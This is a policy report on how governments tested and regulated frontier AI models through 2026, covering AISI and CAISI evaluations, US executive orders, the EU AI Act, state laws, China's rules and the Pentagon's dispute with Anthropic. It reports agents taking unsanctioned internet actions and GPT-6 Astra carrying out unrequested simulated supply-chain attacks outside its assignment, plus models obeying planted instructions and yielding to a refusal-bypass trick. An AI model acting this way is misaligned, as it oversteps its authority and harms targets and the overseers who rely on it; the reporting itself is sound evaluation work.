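AISI's best-known results of 2026 concern models from American labs. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back, was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July four publicly available models had passed the test, and the strongest succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The test's simulated network has nobody defending it, so these results do not show that the models could break into a well-guarded company.

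The July figures come from AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Kyle had promised that AISI would test models from anywhere, open or closed, and the institute tested this one within a week of its release.

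In August AISI reported on how agents behave when they have a route to the internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs. This is the kind of risk that Kyle had described as coming from the models themselves, since nobody had told the agents to do these things. The rate, about 8% of runs, also shows why testers need time. If each run has an independent 8.2% chance of producing such behaviour, the chance of seeing none of it in *n* runs is

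(1 − 0.082)ⁿ

In ten runs, testers would miss the behaviour entirely about 43% of the time. They would need about 35 runs to reduce that to 5%. A lab that gave testers only a few days with a slow and expensive model might get a reassuring report by luck.

AISI's September results on GPT-6 Astra are more alarming. It tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, and these took place entirely in simulation. Customers do not get the version that AISI tested, but a thief who obtained the model could use it without the classifiers.

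AISI published these results on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, so the public learned of them too late to influence the launch. AISI may have told OpenAI about them earlier in private.

### What CAISI tested and what it published

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased frontier models. It had published very few. At the end of 2024, under its old name, the American institute and its British counterpart released two joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The most prominent assessments under its new name were of Chinese models.

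The first evaluation came in September 2025, in response to the president's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to study and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* in December, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026.

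| Chinese model | What CAISI reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | With a common trick for getting around refusals, the most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind leading American models |
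| Kimi K3, with AISI | 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 76% for the leading American models |

Some of this is useful safety work. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey planted malicious instructions, which a company choosing a model ought to know. But the testers also measured downloads, prices and how often a model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which have little to do with severe risk. Lutnick summarised the DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". Britain had told its institute to leave free speech alone, while the American institute, whose minister had complained of censorship, now measured censorship in Chinese models.

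The testers do not seem to have bent their results to suit him. They reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, which does not flatter American industry. Any bias lay in the choice of models. That choice partly reflected access, since CAISI could download the Chinese models without asking anybody, while American developers supplied their unreleased models in confidence. Readers interested in the safety of American models learned about them only as a standard of comparison.

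CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to halt them while agencies put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed sources. The story also says the White House told CAISI to take down its notice about the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's list of the center's work partly supports this, because it omits the notice, which NIST had already emailed to subscribers.

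The joint report on Kimi K3 came out about six weeks after the halt, so AP's statement that the center has "stopped publishing its research" is slightly too strong. Still, members of Congress were asking in August why so few reports were coming out. In October the center, by then renamed CAISSI, joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover cases in which agents act without instruction in ways that undermine the controls on them. Loss of control was not on Lutnick's list, but it had returned to the center's work after such cases occurred over the summer.

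CAISI meanwhile lost two directors between April and July. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

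### Critics and defenders

After Britain renamed AISI, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect that the British institute would examine the risks of military AI. But she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny that gives these systems a clean chit", and wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships. The government defended the renaming by saying the institute would do the same work with a clearer focus.

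The published record of 2026 mostly supports the government. AISI reported problems with both Mythos and Astra, and the Astra results embarrassed a company it relies on for access. Khlaaf's point about partnerships still stands, because AISI's agreement with Anthropic is a conflict of interest even if it has not visibly softened any finding. Her worry about military systems is harder to check, since any work AISI does with defence scientists is unlikely to be made public.

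The American renaming drew a sharper reaction. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, called the letter added to the institute's acronym "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He argued that the country was trading long-term risk reduction and public accountability for innovation, speed and competition. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, however, described the center's primary role as "more or less the same" and noted that several of Biden's AI policies had survived the change of president.

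In the first year, the defenders were right about the testing, since CAISI kept its agreements, continued to test models before release and signed up three more companies. But Carvao was also right about what the public saw, which was mainly a comparison of American and Chinese products.

Since June 2026 the evidence has favoured the critics, though not for the reason they predicted. Officials became alarmed about cyberattacks and moved testing towards the security agencies, whereas the critics had feared that the administration would neglect testing for the sake of speed. The NSA now has a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director would not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it. The Federation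 of American Scientists criticised this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake.

This may well mean that the American government now takes some risks more seriously. Defenders also argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker. But AISI publishes results without the methods, while the American government has kept even the rules of its programme secret. It finished the testing framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

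The labs defended CAISI. A few days before news of the halt, OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and it had discussed with officials the importance of preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times. On this question, OpenAI wanted more government testing than the White House was willing to have done in public, while David Sacks and other advisers warned that too much testing would slow releases. OpenAI's position also suited its interests, because CAISI was a familiar partner that could not delay a product, whereas security officials might judge a model too risky and try to hold it back.

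## Laws and orders governments made, withdrew or blocked

When a government tests models only with developers' permission, it learns only what they agree to show it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that went further by requiring developers of the largest models to report on them to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Since then, nearly all the binding rules on frontier models have come from the European Union, a few American states and China.

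### The reporting duty of October 2023

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included models that made it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, or that could escape human control by deception. A model counted even if the developer sold it with safeguards against those uses. Anthropic had adopted the same strict approach six weeks earlier.

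Officials cannot observe such abilities in a model that is still in training, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could define better criteria. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, from a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second upwards. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would reach the threshold for models in

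10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

At a third of its theoretical speed, which is more realistic, it would need about five weeks. No model known at the time had used that much computing power, so Biden's officials were writing rules for future models.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the finished model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and describe what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real events and self-replication. During that period, a developer that had run no tests had no results to report. The reporting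 rules did not let officials stop a training run or a release.

Congress had passed no AI law that could support such a reporting duty, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Commerce Department therefore had to present the duty in the Federal Register (2024) as a survey of the defence industry. The department wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests, but it also wanted to know whether it should act to "stimulate development" of the same models.

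The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring them to report every quarter on their recent work and their plans for the next six months. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters by October. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything they would not otherwise have known.

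### Revocation and "AI dominance"

Trump revoked the order, including its reporting requirements for companies, on 20 January 2025, 360 days after the survey went out. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers. Trump kept another Biden order, signed a week earlier, that supported the energy needs of AI data centres and offered federal sites for them (Shepardson, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025).

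The revocation of Biden's order mattered most for xAI and Meta, which had announced no testing agreements with the American safety institute. The order had apparently been the only federal rule requiring those two companies to report a dangerous test result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the institute remained in place.

Three days later Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that made it official policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with this policy. Until they could do so, they were to grant every available exemption. The word "safe" appears only once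 in the text, in the title of Biden's order, which Trump had just revoked.

### Paris and two promises that governments did not keep

Vice President Vance took the new policy to the Paris summit on 11 February. He told the other leaders, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Washington Times (2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

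The Paris summit was also the deadline for a promise governments had made to one another. In May 2024, the day after companies at the Seoul summit agreed to publish risk frameworks, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement undertaking to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and to develop proposals before Paris. Their examples included meaningful help for terrorists seeking chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight, much the same dangers as the labs had covered in their frameworks.

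Governments published the scientific review they had commissioned at Bletchley in time for the Paris summit. But they did not agree on any thresholds there, and apparently have not since. Most of the companies that promised frameworks had produced one by the end of 2025, though some were late. Agreement among 27 states is harder than agreement within one company, but the ministers chose the deadline themselves. The labs did better than governments on this promise, even counting the weakest frameworks.

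The Paris summit's own declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Some 60 countries and blocs signed it, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The Americans gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they disliked the references to inclusivity and the emphasis on multilateral action.

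Observers disagreed about what Britain's refusal to sign the declaration meant. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected it with the renaming of the institute that week and concluded that Britain was following America towards innovation without regulation. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested more favourably that Britain was defending the legacy of Bletchley against a text that had abandoned it. AISI's publications since then fit the RUSI interpretation better. Signing the declaration is also weak evidence of caution, since a government could do so without addressing severe risks.

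The damage to the summits lasted longer. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign, and that people working on AI safety had expected the process to survive a change of priorities. India named the next meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

Britain has also failed to keep a promise at home. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government included a vaguer version in its first legislative programme that July, but more than two years later it had still not introduced a bill. In the same sentence of the manifesto, Labour promised to ban making sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed that ban, which restricts users rather than labs, in 2025.

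Anyone who faults Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment should also fault Britain for not legislating, because both had the same reasons, competition and fear of losing influence. Ministers can say that AISI gets access to models without a law, and a bill aimed at American companies would probably have caused a quarrel with Washington. But the British government was still relying on companies when Ed Miliband warned the Security Council against doing so.

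### The Action Plan and the campaign against state laws

On 23 July 2025 the White House released the plan that Trump's January order had called for. It outlined more than 90 federal actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure and international leadership, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of the actions aimed to speed up AI, but the plan was less dismissive of risk than Vance's speech.

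The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to trust in defence work. It recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack, all of which safety researchers had worked on for years. It also called for testing sites and for guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI systems. The plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and it proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

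These were sensible measures, and a government indifferent to severe risk would not have included them. But they imposed duties on agencies and grant recipients, not on labs. The plan also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, so states with "burdensome" rules might lose some.

Trump's allies tried twice in 2025 to pass a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt through the annual defence bill failed at the end of the year. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also called for a draft federal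 law to replace state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

There is a reasonable case for one national standard, since a small developer can hardly follow fifty sets of rules. But Washington offered no national safety standard to replace the state laws the order attacked, which makes the order harder to defend on that ground. The order was also weaker than it sounded, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. State laws of this kind generally stand unless Congress acts, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

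Frontier labs were divided over the administration's push to block state AI rules. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for federal protection from the many state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against the ten-year ban on state rules while the Senate was considering it.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

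Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after a postponement. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days with a new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order gave it up to 30 days, and only if the developer agreed.

In some ways Trump's order still went further than Biden's, which asked for reports, because it provided for officials to examine the model itself. The 30 days also come earlier than most summaries suggest. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places them before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as the operators of power grids or banks, and therefore well before the public gets it.

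In other ways Trump's order was much narrower. It covers a model only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas Biden's reporting duty had covered biological weapons and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways a dangerous model could escape review: its developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the 30 days could be too short to find the problem. The service also notes that the order provided no new funding and continued a shift from safety, meaning how models themselves behave, to security against outside threats. Although participation under the order is voluntary, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

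In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he was grateful to see the order "move incrementally towards a greater role for government". He then asked for a system Trump had ruled out, in which qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, under rules to prevent political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

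He took his model from the regulation of aircraft, cars and drugs. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, also oversees AI medical devices, and Rost rated that regime strong on accountability because the agency sees the evidence, hears objections in public and can order a recall. But none of the more than 1,250 such devices it had authorised by early 2025 used generative AI, and nearly all were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. A regulator with the same powers over frontier models would need far more expertise than CAISI can afford.

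### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union already has a version of what Amodei asked for. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

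Zhang and colleagues list four risks that the Code of Practice covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest existing risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of guilt, which should make companies more willing to report incidents.

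A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. These choices match what the labs had volunteered before, when Meta was also the most reluctant.

The EU has also retreated, though on a different part of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay is weak evidence of how the EU treats severe risks from frontier models, because the rules for those models went ahead on schedule. But it closely resembles what the labs did with their frameworks, in that the EU made a demanding promise, found it hard to carry out while competitors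 had no such rules, and loosened it shortly before it fell due.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature approved a much tougher bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

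The labs' conduct over this bill is among the strongest evidence against them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments that weakened it, then told Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Most of the labs worked against binding rules that legislators were prepared to impose, a little over a year after their leaders had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

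Amodei has since written that Anthropic asked only for transparency in those years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argues that early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The argument is reasonable, but it fits SB 1047 less well than he implies, because the bill let developers write their own safety plans and mostly required them to take reasonable care.

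Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The law omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its audit requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

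New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state laws. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass, and says such laws are no longer enough.

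### China's binding rules

China was the first country to require companies to submit AI services for review before release. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider must register a public generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reasonably reliable. A non-binding technical standard from April 2025 gives specific criteria for these assessments across 31 categories of risk, from content and discrimination to commercial fairness.

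The Chinese government has a power over releases that no American agency has by statute, but uses it mainly for purposes other than preventing catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the binding rules deal mostly with content and ordinary security. They urge regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk, which implies that the rules did not yet require them. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square could pass its assessment even if it would help somebody make a pathogen.

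China's official thinking on AI risk has moved faster than its law. In February 2025, its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Nonbinding official guidance that September named loss of human control as a risk to prevent. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, beginning with a set that 17 of them signed in December 2024. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but did not publish the results, so outsiders have less to check than they do with the American labs.

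### Which governments required more than labs had volunteered

| Rule | Main duty on a frontier lab | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Report training plans, security and test results | No |
| US order, June 2026 | None, though a lab may offer up to 30 days' access | No |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | Yes |
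| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No |
| China's measures of 2023 | Register and pass a security assessment before launch | Yes |

The EU's AI Act required more than the labs had volunteered. Anthropic's framework matched or exceeded many of the Act's individual duties, but no lab had offered to let a regulator recall its model. China's power over releases also exceeds anything the labs had offered, though it mostly addresses different dangers.

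Biden's order required more disclosure but less restraint than the labs had promised. The White House commitments of July 2023 had not required companies to tell the government what they planned to train. But the order contained nothing like Anthropic's pause commitment.

Anthropic's own policy already met most of the requirements in California's law. The law matters more for xAI and Meta because it stops them from quietly ignoring their published policies. Since January 2025, the federal government has required less of the leading labs than they offered, and in its June 2026 order it mostly invited them to do what OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing since 2024. Britain has required nothing and relies on labs to give it access to their models voluntarily.

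Whether a legal duty restrains a lab also depends on the fine for breaking it. A lab with $50 billion in annual sales that expects a new model to bring in another $5 billion a year (both figures are invented) would lose about $13.7 million in revenue for each day it delayed the release. California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than two hours of that revenue, so a lab that cared only about money would release the model and pay. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual sales, which for this lab is $1.5 billion, or about 110 days of revenue from the model. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a lab would also lose customers and reputation by breaking a safety law. But of the fines in force in Europe and the American states, only the EU's is large enough that a delay of several weeks would cost the lab less than the fine.

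## Military use of AI and the limits placed on it

Hardly any rules on frontier models apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and American state laws regulate developers rather than armed forces. The remaining limits are the rules defence departments set for themselves and the terms on which companies sell to them. In the United States, officials and labs both loosened these limits between 2024 and 2026. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models, the Pentagon excluded the company from its contracts.

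### How the labs opened their models to the military

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company removed those words. OpenAI still banned customers from using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, but said it wanted to permit some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. By December, it was working with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on systems to detect and counter hostile drones.

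Google had made a firmer promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which its software analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. It let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. The second version of Google DeepMind's risk framework, which renewed its promises about catastrophic misuse, has the same date.

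Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, although its licence banned military use for everyone else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that American defence and intelligence agencies had also used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers got. By January 2026 those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

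By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Selling to its own country's armed forces does not by itself make a lab careless, and someone who fears an authoritarian lead in AI may consider it a duty. But OpenAI and Google had presented their bans as matters of principle, and neither ban lasted once the Pentagon became an important customer.

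### The Pentagon's rules for itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

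The Biden administration added a broader framework in October 2024, alongside a national security memorandum on AI. The framework forbade agencies to remove people from the decisions that lead a president to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It also forbade uses that would unlawfully suppress free speech. It required testing, risk assessment and human oversight for other high-impact uses, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive many of these safeguards. A month later, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

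The framework may no longer restrain the Pentagon. Biden's 2023 executive order had called for the memorandum, so the memorandum fell under the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to bring all its existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy.

Hegseth signed that strategy on 9 January 2026 on behalf of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He told the military to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models whose aims do not quite match people's. This is the danger that worries the labs most. Anthropic gave a similar reason the following month for dropping its pause commitment.

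Several of Hegseth's orders put this ranking into practice. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He told officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification, if they slowed experiments, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. One of his projects would develop AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", or finding and striking targets.

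He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, is department policy, so on paper the board could waive it. There is no public sign that it has done so.

Finally, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever limits the maker sets. The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic.

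### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to reach three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave, an engineering judgement that better models could change.

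Both restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model it had already delivered. The restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon's good faith. This makes it harder to believe that they would have paralysed an operation, but it also made them weak safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because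 he would be forcing Anthropic to supply a product that he was also threatening to exclude as a risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that he "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

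### The designations of March 2026

On the afternoon of 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if the work had nothing to do with defence.

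Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its official letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would still want a contract with a company he had just described as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

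The supply chain risk label had usually been for companies linked to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

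Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because each statute has its own route for appeals. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the D.C. Circuit judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

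### Why two courts disagreed

Lin gave her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one. Both courts judged the same events, but under different laws.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
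| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic's public criticism cause the designation? | Yes | No |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No, because Anthropic could contest the decision promptly afterwards |
| Effect | Cancelled the designation, the wider boycott and most agencies' bans | Let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Congress wrote Section 3252 after senators worried in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin found that this definition does not cover a company that openly argues about contract terms. The government had also backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It conceded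 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

FASCSA, a 2018 law, covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, so the law covers only people who intend harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law required malice. The majority disagreed, and the list of acts gives its reading some support, since a supplier could extract data without malicious intent.

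According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings, the majority's reading means that ordinary training can count as manipulation. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and Claude might decline one in the middle of an operation. It would not matter that Anthropic meant no harm and could not alter the model after delivery. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

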